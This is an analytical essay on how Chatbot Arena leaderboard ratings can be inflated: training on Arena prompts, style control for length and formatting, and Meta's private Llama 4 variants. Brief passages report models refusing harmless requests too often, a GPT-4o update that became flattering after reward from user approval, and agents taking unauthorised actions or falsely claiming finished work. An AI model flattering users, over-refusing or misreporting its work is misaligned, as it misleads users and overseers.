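Gemma 2 is a family of open models from Google DeepMind with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024), states that the developers used "the prompts, but not the answers" from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They added these prompts to a larger collection, and a bigger model wrote most of the answers for supervised fine-tuning. They then used the same collection of prompts for RLHF, so the LMSYS prompts could affect both stages.

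The reward model was at least ten times the size of the model being trained, and the developers designed it with longer conversations in mind. They trained it on English preference data but did not name the source. Gemma 2 is a documented case of training on prompts from the Arena's website, but there is no evidence that Google used Arena votes.

Google published no estimate of how much the LMSYS prompts helped, though it did test some other choices separately. For example, having a 2-billion-parameter model learn from a larger one raised its average on three benchmarks from 60.3 to 67.7. A similar test of the prompts would have required a second Gemma 2 trained without them, and *Gemma 2* reports no such model.

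What Google did report was how the finished models ranked on the Arena.

| Gemma 2 model | Rating | Model Google compared it with | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27B | 1,218 | Llama 3 70B | 1,206 |
| 9B | 1,187 | GPT-4-0314 | 1,186 |
| 2B | 1,126 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 1,116 |

Most surprisingly, the 9B model had the same Arena rating as the March 2023 version of GPT-4, even though it scored 72.3% on MMLU, compared with the 86.4% listed for GPT-4 in the 2023 leaderboard files. The 27B model was 12 points ahead of Llama 3 70B on the Arena, although before post-training it had scored lower on four of five standard tests. Voters evidently liked Gemma 2's answers more than its test scores would suggest. Training on Arena-like prompts may be part of the reason, but the teacher model, the reward model or something else in Google's post-training may also have contributed.

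Google also paid for human evaluations outside the Arena. Raters followed 500 scenarios, with an average of 8.4 user messages per conversation, and scored their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The older Gemma 1.1 7B averaged 3.32 and Gemma 2 9B averaged 4.04. Even the smaller Gemma 2 2B, at 3.64, scored higher than the older 7B model. On a separate set of single prompts, Gemma 2 9B followed every instruction in 34.1% of cases, compared with 24.3% for Gemma 1.1 7B. Raters outside the Arena therefore also preferred the new models, including in conversations much longer than a typical battle, which suggests that at least some of Gemma 2's improvement was general.

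### The fine-tuning experiment

Singh and colleagues tested the effect of Arena data directly. They started with the 7-billion-parameter base model behind Cohere's Command models and fine-tuned three copies of it. The copies differed only in the share of their training mix that came from Arena battles, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, multilingual tasks, maths and code. They trained each copy for 1,300 steps of 128 examples, about 166,000 examples in all.

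They compared the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that the Arena team had selected from real conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each copy's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. They also gave all three copies the MMLU exam.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

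The headline result was a relative gain of 112%, from a win rate of 23.5% to 49.9%, or 26 percentage points. The model went from losing about three comparisons in four to being about even with Llama 3.1 8B. If these comparisons had been Arena votes, the gain would have been about 204 rating points, about 154 of which came with the first 30% of Arena data.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge and no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show that a 112% gain is possible on the Arena itself. This is a fair objection to the size of the effect. The version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, kept the figure but made clear that it refers to ArenaHard.

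Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena rankings. But that correlation comes from comparing many models from different developers, and it may not hold for a model trained on data from the same source as the test. The training could teach a style that GPT-4o rates more highly than people do. The live rating would probably still rise at least a little, since the training data came from the same public that votes on the Arena.

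A live test would have been practical. Singh and colleagues calculate that a rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points. With that many votes for each copy, the Arena could have detected a difference of about 18 points between two copies. Even a true effect a tenth as large as the ArenaHard figure would have been just large enough to detect.

### Did the training improve anything else?

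Singh and colleagues took the MMLU results as a sign that the gains were specific to the Arena. The scores did not rise with the share of Arena data, but they did not fall steadily either, since the copy trained on 70% Arena data scored higher than the copy trained on 30%. With only one training run per mix, differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

MMLU is also a poor test of whether a chatbot has become more helpful. It mostly measures knowledge, which a model acquires before post-training, so a short round of fine-tuning was unlikely to change the score much. Google's post-training raised the MMLU scores of the two larger Gemma 2 models by only one point each, even though independent raters found the finished models much better than their predecessors. We would therefore expect a flat MMLU score whether Cohere's model had become more helpful in general or only better at Arena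 prompts.

Better answers may also explain the gain, because adding Arena data changed both the prompts and the answers the model learned from. It also reduced the share of Cohere's multilingual data in the training mix. Because ArenaHard and MMLU are both in English, neither would show whether the model had become worse in other languages. Having people judge the three copies on chat prompts from another source, such as a company's customer service records, would help show how general the gain was.

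Singh and colleagues believe they underestimated the possible gain. They trained only three copies, did not tune the settings, and estimated that some companies could have five to ten times as much Arena data. More data would probably help, but in their experiment the second increase in Arena data produced a much smaller gain than the first. The AI judge could also have made the gain look larger than it would be with human voters, so it is unclear whether the estimate is too low or too high.

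### Why a little Arena data can help so much

One reason is that people often send the same prompts. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-message conversations that the Arena sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates reduced a month's prompts by 20.14% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025. Some of these repeats may have come from battles between two Cohere models, in which both received the same prompt. But such battles would not explain why 7.3% of December's prompts appeared again, word for word, in January. Counting near-duplicates raised this to 9%.

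Repeated prompts carry less weight in the ratings than in the raw traffic, because the Arena limits how many votes it keeps on the most common ones. Because 91% of prompts have no close match in the previous month, memorising old answers would not help a developer much. Learning the general kinds of request that recur is probably more useful.

Chiang and colleagues found hundreds of topics on the Arena, but different topics often call for similar skills. When Zheng and colleagues sorted 100,000 English conversations from the 2023 dataset into 20 broad groups, most of the questions were about coding and software. Two groups contained many prompts built from the same template, and people may have submitted these prompts with scripts. In LMArena's data from mid-2025, about 26% of prompts still involved coding.

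The mix of prompts changes over time. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A developer with last month's prompts can therefore predict future prompts better than one who relies on the public dataset from 2023.

Arena conversations are also short. They averaged two turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1.2 in an earlier release of 33,000 Arena battles. In the mid-2025 data, only 17.76% of prompts were in the multi-turn category, even though LMArena had by then made it easier to continue after a vote. A developer can therefore prepare a model for most Arena conversations by training it to answer a single message well, which is much easier than training it to keep track of a long project. The direct chat votes that the Arena began counting in 2026 come from longer conversations, so training for single answers may now help less.

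Finally, a model only has to please voters on average. One person's vote is hard to predict, but individual quirks largely cancel out over thousands of votes, so a reward model can learn the preferences that voters share. Length and formatting are among the easiest to learn. The reward model also learns voters' shared mistakes. If voters regularly miss a certain kind of factual error, it won't learn to penalize that error.

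### Is this a fair way to improve?

There is a good case for training on Arena data. Developers use human feedback to make their models more helpful to people, and Arena votes are feedback from a very large group of people. The Arena team has encouraged this use of its data. Zheng and colleagues presented training new assistants as one of the main uses of their dataset. In its response to the Cohere study, LMArena argued that any sizeable rise in a model's score has to come from a real improvement. That is nearly true by definition if an improvement means that Arena voters like the answers more, but people outside the Arena might not notice the improvement.

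Training on Arena data is also different from training on an exam's questions and answers. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) distinguish training on test data, which they consider wrong, from using knowledge of the test's tasks during training, which they don't. Most of what a developer does with old Arena prompts is the second kind, except when it trains on the small share of prompts that reappear word for word.

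But even acceptable preparation can make a comparison misleading. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models scored higher on MMLU than older models trained with the same amount of computing. The advantage disappeared when every model was trained on the same test-relevant material before being tested. Better preparation for MMLU therefore accounted for what had looked like progress in training methods.

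The Arena could have the same problem, because a model whose developer has studied Arena prompts may beat an equally capable one whose developer hasn't. The same remedy, training every model on the same Arena data before comparing them, would work in principle. But the Arena can't retrain models that companies keep on their own servers, and the resulting ratings would describe specially prepared models rather than the ones people use.

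A more practical approach is to check whether an improvement shows up elsewhere. Suppose a model gains 50 points after training on Arena data. If the gain is general, people from another background should also prefer the new version on their own prompts, as Google's raters did with Gemma 2. The gain should also remain when the Arena counts only votes on prompts unlike those in the training data. A narrow gain would shrink in both cases. Tests with checkable answers can show whether the model has also become more accurate.

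Only the developer can do some of these checks, because outsiders don't know what a model trained on. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that most developers publish no figures on the overlap between their training data and the tests they report, and argued that they should. For the Arena, it would be useful for developers to disclose whether they used Arena votes and how recent their training prompts were, since a measure of word-for-word overlap would miss most of the benefit of training on Arena data.

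### What the leaderboard encourages

A public ranking also affects which abilities developers choose to work on. If a model won half of its battles overall, and training raised its win rate on coding prompts from 50% to 70%, its overall win rate would rise to about 55%, which would add around 36 points to its rating. The same improvement in maths, which made up 7% of prompts in the mid-2025 data, would add only about 10. A developer who cares about the rating therefore has a reason to put coding first, even if its customers need maths more.

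*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes two analyses of these incentives. One treats leaderboard competition as a game in which developers decide how much to spend on training for the benchmark. The other warns that models could specialise in whatever skills the prompts overrepresent. For benchmarks made up of many fixed datasets, *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) gives a method for calculating how many of them a developer would have to train on to reach first place. The calculation doesn't apply directly to the Arena, which has no fixed datasets, but developers could target its most common kinds of prompt in a similar way.

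*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a shared leaderboard leads developers with different strengths to invest in the same capabilities, although economists might expect competitors to specialise. This is a theoretical result, not a measurement of what companies have done. If it applies to the Arena, we should expect developers to put more effort into the short, coding-heavy conversations that its voters bring, and less into work that would set their models apart.

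## Longer and better formatted answers: GPT-4o mini and style control

In July 2024, GPT-4o mini rose to the top of the Arena. It was a smaller, cheaper version of OpenAI's leading model, GPT-4o, and many users doubted that it belonged there. The Arena's operators responded by publishing some of its battles. A month later they introduced style control, which is now part of the main rating.

### A small model near the top

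OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) listed the model's price as 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). That was about a tenth of the price of earlier leading models and over 60% less than GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o mini scored 82% on MMLU, lower than the original GPT-4, but OpenAI reported on the day of release that Arena voters preferred it to GPT-4.

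GPT-4o mini then tied for first place with GPT-4o. The electronics news site EEWorld wrote that the ranking clearly didn't match users' experience, and that the Arena's reputation had suffered. In Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, Lambert argued that people would expect GPT-4o mini to be nowhere near the top three on a test of peak ability.

GPT-4o mini didn't stay tied with GPT-4o, but its rating stayed high. By 2 April 2025 it had 70,032 votes and 1,272 points. GPT-4o was 13 points higher, which means it would win about 52% of battles between the two. GPT-4o mini was 4 points above the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model in July 2024. Each rating had a margin of error of about 3 points, so voters liked the small model's answers about as much as Claude's.

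### What the released battles showed

LMSYS released 1,000 of GPT-4o mini's battles and named three things that had affected the votes: how often a model refused a request, how long its answers were, and how it formatted them. Lambert read through the battles, especially those against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and similarly concluded that GPT-4o mini had a distinctive style, with many lists and line breaks, and that Claude refused "a tad too many requests".

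Even a few refusals can lower a model's rating. Suppose two models are equally good, but one refuses 5% of requests and loses all of those battles. The other model then wins 52.5% of the time overall, which corresponds to a lead of about 17 points.

Whether that lead is deserved depends on the requests. If a model refuses a harmless question, the user has good reason to vote for the other model. But a model that rightly refuses a dangerous request will probably lose that vote too, and both losses count the same in the rating.

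The effects of length and formatting are harder to judge from individual battles, because a list can make instructions easier to follow or make a thin answer look thorough. LMSYS had to look at the whole set of votes to find out how much these features affected the ratings.

### How style control works

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features to the Bradley–Terry calculation: the length of an answer in tokens, and the number of headers, bold passages and lists it contains. The formula becomes

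logit P(A beats B) = rating A − rating B + γ·z

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, log(P / (1 − P)). In this formula, one unit of rating equals about 174 points on the leaderboard. The four numbers in z describe how the two answers differ in style, and the four in γ describe how much voters respond to each difference. The calculation estimates γ together with the ratings, as it does the corrections for direct-chat votes.

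For length, z starts as

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional, so a gap of 20 tokens counts as 2% between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 33% between answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS calculated the other three features in the same way, then normalised all four so that their effects could be compared. Normalisation usually makes one unit equal to one standard deviation, which is roughly the typical size of the difference across all battles.

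Suppose the invented model Ash wins 64% of its battles against the invented model Birch, a raw lead of 100 points. Ash's answers are one unit longer and contain one unit more lists, with no difference in headers or bold text. LMSYS estimated γ at 0.249 for length and 0.031 for lists, so style adds 0.280 to the logit, or about 49 points. Ash's style-controlled lead is the remaining 51 points. If both models wrote answers of the same length with the same number of lists, we would expect Ash to win about 57% of the time.

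If Ash's answers were always exactly one unit longer than Birch's, we couldn't tell from their battles whether voters liked the content or the length. Estimating γ requires the difference in length to vary between battles. Birch writes the longer answer on some prompts, and thousands of battles between other models also show how often the longer answer wins.

### Length matters most

LMSYS ran the calculation three times, with different features included.

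| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When length, lists, headers and bold text are all included, an answer that is one unit longer gains the equivalent of 43 points, enough for a model to win 56% of battles against an otherwise equal one. Lists, headers and bold text together add about 13 points. The 56-point total is slightly more than GPT-4 Turbo's 51-point jump in November 2023, although two models rarely differ by a full unit on every feature.

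Lists seem much more important when the calculation leaves out length. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so without a term for length, the coefficient for lists includes much of the effect of length. Adding length reduces the coefficient for lists by almost three quarters, while the coefficient for length is only slightly smaller than when length is the only style term.

Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, runs a rival leaderboard called Showdown, which also uses the Bradley–Terry model. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) found that Showdown's users, like the Arena's, have strong preferences about length and formatting. Showdown corrects for both, and for how long an answer takes to load, which the Arena's 2024 formula did not include.

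### Which models rose and fell

Style control changed the August 2024 ranking considerably. The ranking gives each model its best possible rank, so several models can share a place, and a small change in rating can move a model several places.

| Model | Overall, raw | Overall, style control | Hard prompts, raw | Hard prompts, style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
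| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 16 | 11 | 11 | 7 |

The two small models fell and both Claude models rose, much as the doubters would have predicted. LMSYS said that Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model, also rose substantially, but its overall rank in this comparison stayed the same. The newest version of ChatGPT's model was first with or without style control, so length and formatting didn't fully explain the top rankings.

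Formatting seems to have helped GPT-4o mini's ranking more than length did, which fits Lambert's description of its answers. Controlling for length alone moved the model from 6th to 8th, while controlling for formatting alone moved it to 11th.

Lambert had suggested giving more weight to the Arena's harder categories, but suspected that the Hard Prompts category mostly contained prompts that only looked hard. Style control corrected GPT-4o mini's position, but giving more weight to hard prompts would not have, because the model ranked higher on them than it did overall.

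By 2 April 2025, style control moved older models well up the ranking. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 was 86th in the raw ranking and 67th with style control, and GPT-4 Turbo was 56th and 42nd. Newer models must generally have been writing longer or more heavily formatted answers, so some of the rise in raw ratings since 2023 came from style. This fits Lambert's view that developers had learned to train for the Arena, but it doesn't show that they were aiming at the leaderboard.

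Style also affects the comparison Google made for Gemma 2. The 9-billion-parameter model had matched the March 2023 GPT-4 on raw rating. In April 2025 it still ranked one place above GPT-4 without style control, but 12 places below it with style control.

### From an option to the default

Style control was at first an alternative view of the leaderboard. It became the default between 2 April 2025, when the text leaderboard still sorted models by raw rating, and 26 August 2025. On that day the Arena made an exception for its search leaderboard, returning it to ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings because style had different effects there.

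Ratings from before and after the switch to style control measure different things, which probably explains much of the fall in GPT-4 Turbo's lead over the March 2023 GPT-4 during 2025. The raw gap between two models predicts how often people will prefer one model's answers as written, while the style-controlled gap predicts how often they would prefer them if both models' answers had the same length and formatting. Gemini 4 Carbon's 7-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon in November 2026 therefore implies a 51% win rate only when their answers match in style. Its actual win rate against Argon could be higher or lower.

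Style control can also change the level of the ratings without any new votes. In its 2025 analysis, LMArena set the scale by fixing Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, at 1,114 points. With such an anchor, style control lowers the ratings of models whose answers are longer than Mixtral's and raises the ratings of those whose answers are shorter. GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 1,250 points in April 2025 to 1,313 in December therefore doesn't show that the model improved.

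A fair comparison over time has to use one kind of rating throughout. The Arena publishes the text leaderboard's history both with and without style control, so readers can do this. Changes in voters' taste seem to be a smaller problem, since LMArena found that the style coefficients had been fairly stable over time.

### When length is a sign of quality

Style control measures an association between style and votes, which may have several causes. For example, a longer answer to a maths question may win because it shows steps the user can check. LMSYS gave a similar example and acknowledged that its analysis couldn't separate the value of the explanation from the effect of length. The coefficient for length therefore probably reflects some real differences in quality.

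This could matter a good deal for a model that explains things well, because the formula makes the same deduction whether the extra words are an explanation or padding. If half of the length effect came from useful content, style control would wrongly remove about 22 points from Ash's lead, which should be about 73 points instead of 51.

Style control also uses one coefficient for every text prompt. Someone who asks for a detailed travel plan may want a long answer, while someone who asks for a capital city probably doesn't. On the search leaderboard, the effects of style depend on the task. An average correction can be too large for some prompts and too small for others, and these errors will cancel out only if models receive and handle similar prompts.

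A randomised experiment would give a better estimate. Researchers could prepare plain and formatted versions of the same answer and show voters one of them at random against a rival's answer. Any difference in the win rate would come from the formatting. Length is harder to test this way, because it's difficult to make an answer much longer without adding information. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of both.

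With style control, training a model to add words or lists no longer raises its rating if voters like the additions only as much as average, because the formula subtracts that average benefit. Shortening answers can now raise the rating if voters on that kind of prompt don't mind. Features outside the formula still have their full effect. For example, GPT-4o mini's advantage from refusing less often would remain in its style-controlled rating, although LMSYS noted that a future version could count words associated with refusals.

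Style control counts the tokens and lists in each answer, so it can't correct for how well the answer fits with what came before. When a user continues a chat after voting, the two new models are shown an earlier answer. LMArena found that including these later votes lowered the style-controlled ratings of every Gemini model and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Gemini models did better when the previous answer also came from a Gemini model.

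### Tone and flattery

A model can also please voters by being warm, confident or complimentary. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues observed in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that newer models on the Arena seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones. That month the Arena said that Meta's Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement that Willison (2025) reposted.

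Chen and colleagues extended style control to include the number of emojis in an answer and its sentiment, meaning how positive or negative it sounds. The Arena acknowledged that positive answers might also be better. As with length, votes alone can't separate the effect of tone from the effect of quality.

Sentiment is also only a rough guide to flattery. An answer can praise a plan because the plan is good, and that should count in the model's favour. It can also agree with a false belief in a neutral tone, which a measure of positive language would miss. Confidence is similar, since whether a firm answer helps or harms the user depends on whether it is right. To correct for either, the Arena would need to know whether the praise or confidence was justified.

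Training a model on users' approval can lead to flattery, as an example from outside the Arena shows. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the training signals that had kept flattery in check. Users who tested the new version before release had seemed to like it.

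Arena votes could reward the same behaviour, because they also record what a user likes at the time. For example, two answers might have the same length and formatting, but one praises the user's weak business plan while the other points out its flaws. Every style difference in the 2024 formula is then zero, so if the praise wins the vote, that model's rating gets the whole benefit.

### Do voters notice factual errors?

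A pleasant style would be less of a concern if voters reliably noticed mistakes, because a wrong answer would usually lose however well it read. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji tested this with answers they had deliberately made worse. Some contained factual errors, some were too short and some had grammatical mistakes. Crowd workers, experts and AI models compared the answers.

The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Wu and Aji chose the flaws themselves, so this is stronger evidence than an association in ordinary votes. Short answers may deserve to lose when they leave out something important, but a false answer is usually worse than an awkwardly written one.

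Wu and Aji also had judges rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This improved the AI judges' judgments, especially on accuracy, but didn't significantly improve the crowd workers'. Adding a question about accuracy to the Arena's voting page might therefore achieve little, because voters can't mark down an error they haven't noticed. Giving them time and a search engine, as Chiang and colleagues did with their graduate students, would probably help more.

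The Arena now measures some kinds of error without relying on votes alone. In October 2026 it introduced an Alignment Index for AI agents, which tracks problems such as false attribution, unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished work. The index covers only agent sessions, so it doesn't correct the text ratings, where an answer with a well-presented mistake can still win if the voter misses it.

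## Testing many versions in private: Llama 4 Maverick

A developer can test several unreleased versions of a model on the Arena and release the one voters like best, while the ratings of the others stay private. This practice drew wide attention in April 2025, when Meta advertised the Arena rating of a chat model it had not released.

### Meta's two Mavericks

On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. Meta announced in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1,417 on the Arena. That score put it second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the version people could download was a different model.

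Users soon noticed that Maverick behaved very differently on the Arena than elsewhere, even when they gave it the standing instructions Meta recommended. Lambert pointed out in Interconnects' *Llama 4* that Meta's own announcement had described the Arena model as an "experimental chat version", which explained the difference. Lambert called this "sneaky" and thought Meta had slighted its community by not releasing the model behind its main result.

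Meta may not have broken a rule. According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the Arena did not expressly forbid customised versions, and Meta had correctly labelled its entry "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". But there was no notice that the result didn't apply to the model people could download. When The Verge asked, Meta said it experiments with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat.

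On 8 April, in a statement that Willison reposted, the Arena said that Meta's interpretation of the Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles and promised to add the downloadable version and update its rules. In those battles, the experimental model consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers with many emoticons (The Decoder, 2025).

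The downloadable version then entered the leaderboard in 32nd place. In the Arena's ranking of 22 November 2026, it was 260th of 427, eight places below Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released in 2024. Most of the drop since 2025 is due to newer models. They don't explain the difference between second and 32nd place, because Meta's two versions faced much the same competition within days of each other.

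The released Maverick ranked about as high on tests with checkable answers as it did on the Arena. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many such tests, it ranked 15th of 101 models at release (the top 15%) and has since fallen to 160th of 248 (about two thirds of the way down), according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. On the Arena, 32nd place was also in roughly the top 15%, and 260th is 61% of the way down. The comparison is rough because the two lists cover different models, but the experimental version's second place on the Arena was well above the released version's rank on either list.

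### What Meta's leaders said later

By the time Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, the released version of Maverick ranked 35th. Zuckerberg said it had been "relatively easy" for Meta's team to tune a version that could be "way at the top", and that the released version ranked lower because it had no such tuning (Patel, *Mark Zuckerberg*, quoted in Willison, 1 May 2025).

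Zuckerberg said that trying too hard to do well on benchmarks like the Arena had "led us astray", and that it had not given Meta AI, the company's assistant, its highest quality, heaviest use or best feedback. Meta AI had almost a billion monthly users, far more than the Arena, so this would be good evidence that pleasing Arena voters doesn't always please everyone else. But Meta published no figures to support the claim, and Zuckerberg had a reason to play down the Arena because Meta's released model had just done badly on it.

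Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder reported. He added that Zuckerberg was "really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun was leaving Meta to start his own company and may have held a grudge. But Meta's own announcement supports him on the Arena result, because it attributes the 1,417 points to a version that Meta didn't release.

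### Twenty-seven private variants

Singh and colleagues ran the fine-tuning experiment with Arena data as part of a wider audit of the Arena, which they published soon after the Maverick episode. They combined several sources that covered 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they were investigating. They disclosed this and how the work began. In late 2024 they noticed that one of Cohere's open models was appearing in few battles, and they asked the Arena's operators why. During that discussion they learned that some companies were testing several private variants at once.

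The Arena leaves private battles out of the data it releases, so Singh and colleagues had to find the variants themselves. They collected about 5,800 battles from the website between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. If a model kept naming the same company, they attributed it to that company. This method can fail because a model trained on answers from another company's models may name that company instead of its own.

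Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta, all in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Reka, a small startup, had one, and academic labs had none. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's leaderboard for models that can interpret images, for a total of 43. The counts could be off by a few, but the Arena did not include Meta's 27 variants in its published list of errors it saw in the audit. The version of the audit accepted by NeurIPS also kept that number, though its abstract no longer named Meta.

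Google had probably been testing several variants at once before that. An experimental Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI retook it on 20 November, and another experimental Gemini model took it the next day. Google could hardly have developed a new model in a day, so it must have had the second one ready.

Private testing also gives a developer more user prompts, which it can use for training whether or not it releases the variants. When Cohere ran three private variants instead of one, the share of Arena prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

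### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer tests N variants that voters like equally well. They all have the same true rating, but each measured rating contains a random error because the number of votes is limited. Assume these errors are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Each variant's measured rating is then correct on average, but the highest of the N ratings is too high on average because of selection bias, since the developer has picked the variant with the luckiest error.

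To calculate its size, start with the chance that one error is smaller than some value x. This is Φ(x/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the largest error to be smaller than x, all N errors must be, so

P(largest error < x) = Φ(x/σ)^N

A single error has an 84% chance of being smaller than σ. With ten variants, the chance that all ten errors are smaller than σ is 0.84¹⁰, or about 18%. In the other 82% of cases, the highest-rated variant is overrated by more than σ.

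The average overstatement is a constant, c, multiplied by σ. The constant depends only on N:

c = ∫ z · N · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

Here φ is the height of the bell curve at z, and the integral covers all values of z. For a model that wins about half its battles, the standard formula gives an error σ of about 6 points after 3,000 votes. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so it would be 10 or 11 points after 1,000 votes, the fewest the Arena now accepts.

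| Equally good variants | Average overstatement | In points, σ = 6 | In points, σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 5 | 8 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 9 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 12 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 13 | 22 |

The first few variants matter most. With σ at 10, going from 1 variant to 10 adds 15 points, while going from 10 to 27 adds only 5 more. Even a limit of three variants, which Singh and colleagues suggested, would leave more than a third of the bias that 27 variants produce.

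Luck on this scale probably can't explain the gap between the two versions of Maverick. An error of 20 points can move a model several places, but the released version ranked 30 places below the experimental one, which also wrote noticeably different answers. Voters must really have preferred the experimental version.

### When one variant really is better

In practice, variants differ in quality as well as luck. If the true ratings of a developer's variants have a standard deviation of τ, the measured ratings have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²), and the highest measured rating is on average c × √(τ² + σ²) above the mean. A fraction τ² / (τ² + σ²) of that advantage comes from real differences in quality, and the rest is luck.

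For example, if τ is 20 points, σ is 10, and the developer tests ten variants, the winner's measured rating will be about 34 points above the average variant. About 27 of those points are a real difference that new voters would confirm, and about 7 are selection bias. Luck accounts for a smaller share of the lead when the variants truly differ more, because the best variant is then more likely to win.

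The Arena relies on this distinction. *Feedback on Figure 7*, its technical note replying to the audit, argued that helping a developer choose its best model "is part of a benchmark's job". This is reasonable if the developer then releases the model it chose, because people get a better chatbot, at least by the standards of Arena voters.

But a real gain in rating can still be misleading when some companies test more variants in private than others. Singh and colleagues simulated two families of models, one slightly weaker on average than the other. The weaker family ranked higher when its developer tested several variants and published the best one, while the other developer submitted a single model. Both ratings could be accurate for the published models, and the leaderboard would still give the wrong idea of which company makes stronger models.

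The choice of variant can also hurt users. Singh and colleagues noted that a developer often ends up with several final candidates, each best at different tasks. The developer may pick one because it has a clear lead on the Arena, even if it is worse at something Arena users seldom ask for.

### The simulated gain

Singh and colleagues simulated testing up to 50 variants from a family with an average rating of 1,200. They reported that testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. This is inconsistent with their summary of the same results, which gives a gain of about 100 points from only ten variants.

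The Arena objected that the simulation only drew numbers from a bell curve, without using the Bradley–Terry model. This doesn't apply to the simulation as Singh and colleagues now describe it in their paper, which includes simulated battles and Bradley–Terry ratings. The Arena also objected, correctly, that the size of the gain depends on the spread of the variants, which Singh and colleagues chose rather than measured on the Arena.

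By the formula above, for the best of 20 variants to be 50 points above average, the measured ratings need a standard deviation of about 27 points. Sampling error alone has a standard deviation of only 6 to 10 points. Because the squares of the standard deviations add, between 86% and 95% of the gain must come from real differences between the variants, and only about 3 to 7 of the 50 points would disappear with new votes. The gain in the simulation therefore comes mostly from choosing a better variant, and its size depends on how much a company's variants really differ.

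The Arena ran its own simulation, starting from real Arena data. The variants were identical, so any gain had to be luck. The Arena put the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 13 points from the simple calculation in the table, so there is little left to dispute about the size of pure selection bias.

The Arena described this as minimal and negligible, which is harder to accept because eleven points is more than the 7-point lead of the first-placed model in November 2026. Eleven points changes the expected win rate by less than two percentage points, so it would make little difference to someone choosing between two models, but it could easily decide which company ranks first.

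### A test with real votes

Singh and colleagues tried private testing themselves. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model, without telling the Arena they were identical. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

The Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the result was not evidence of a difference. That is true, and the copies were in fact identical. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, or a σ of about 11. With that much error, identical copies would differ by 17 points or more in over a quarter of such tests. The result fits the theory, and a developer who could keep only the higher score would have gained four places by luck.

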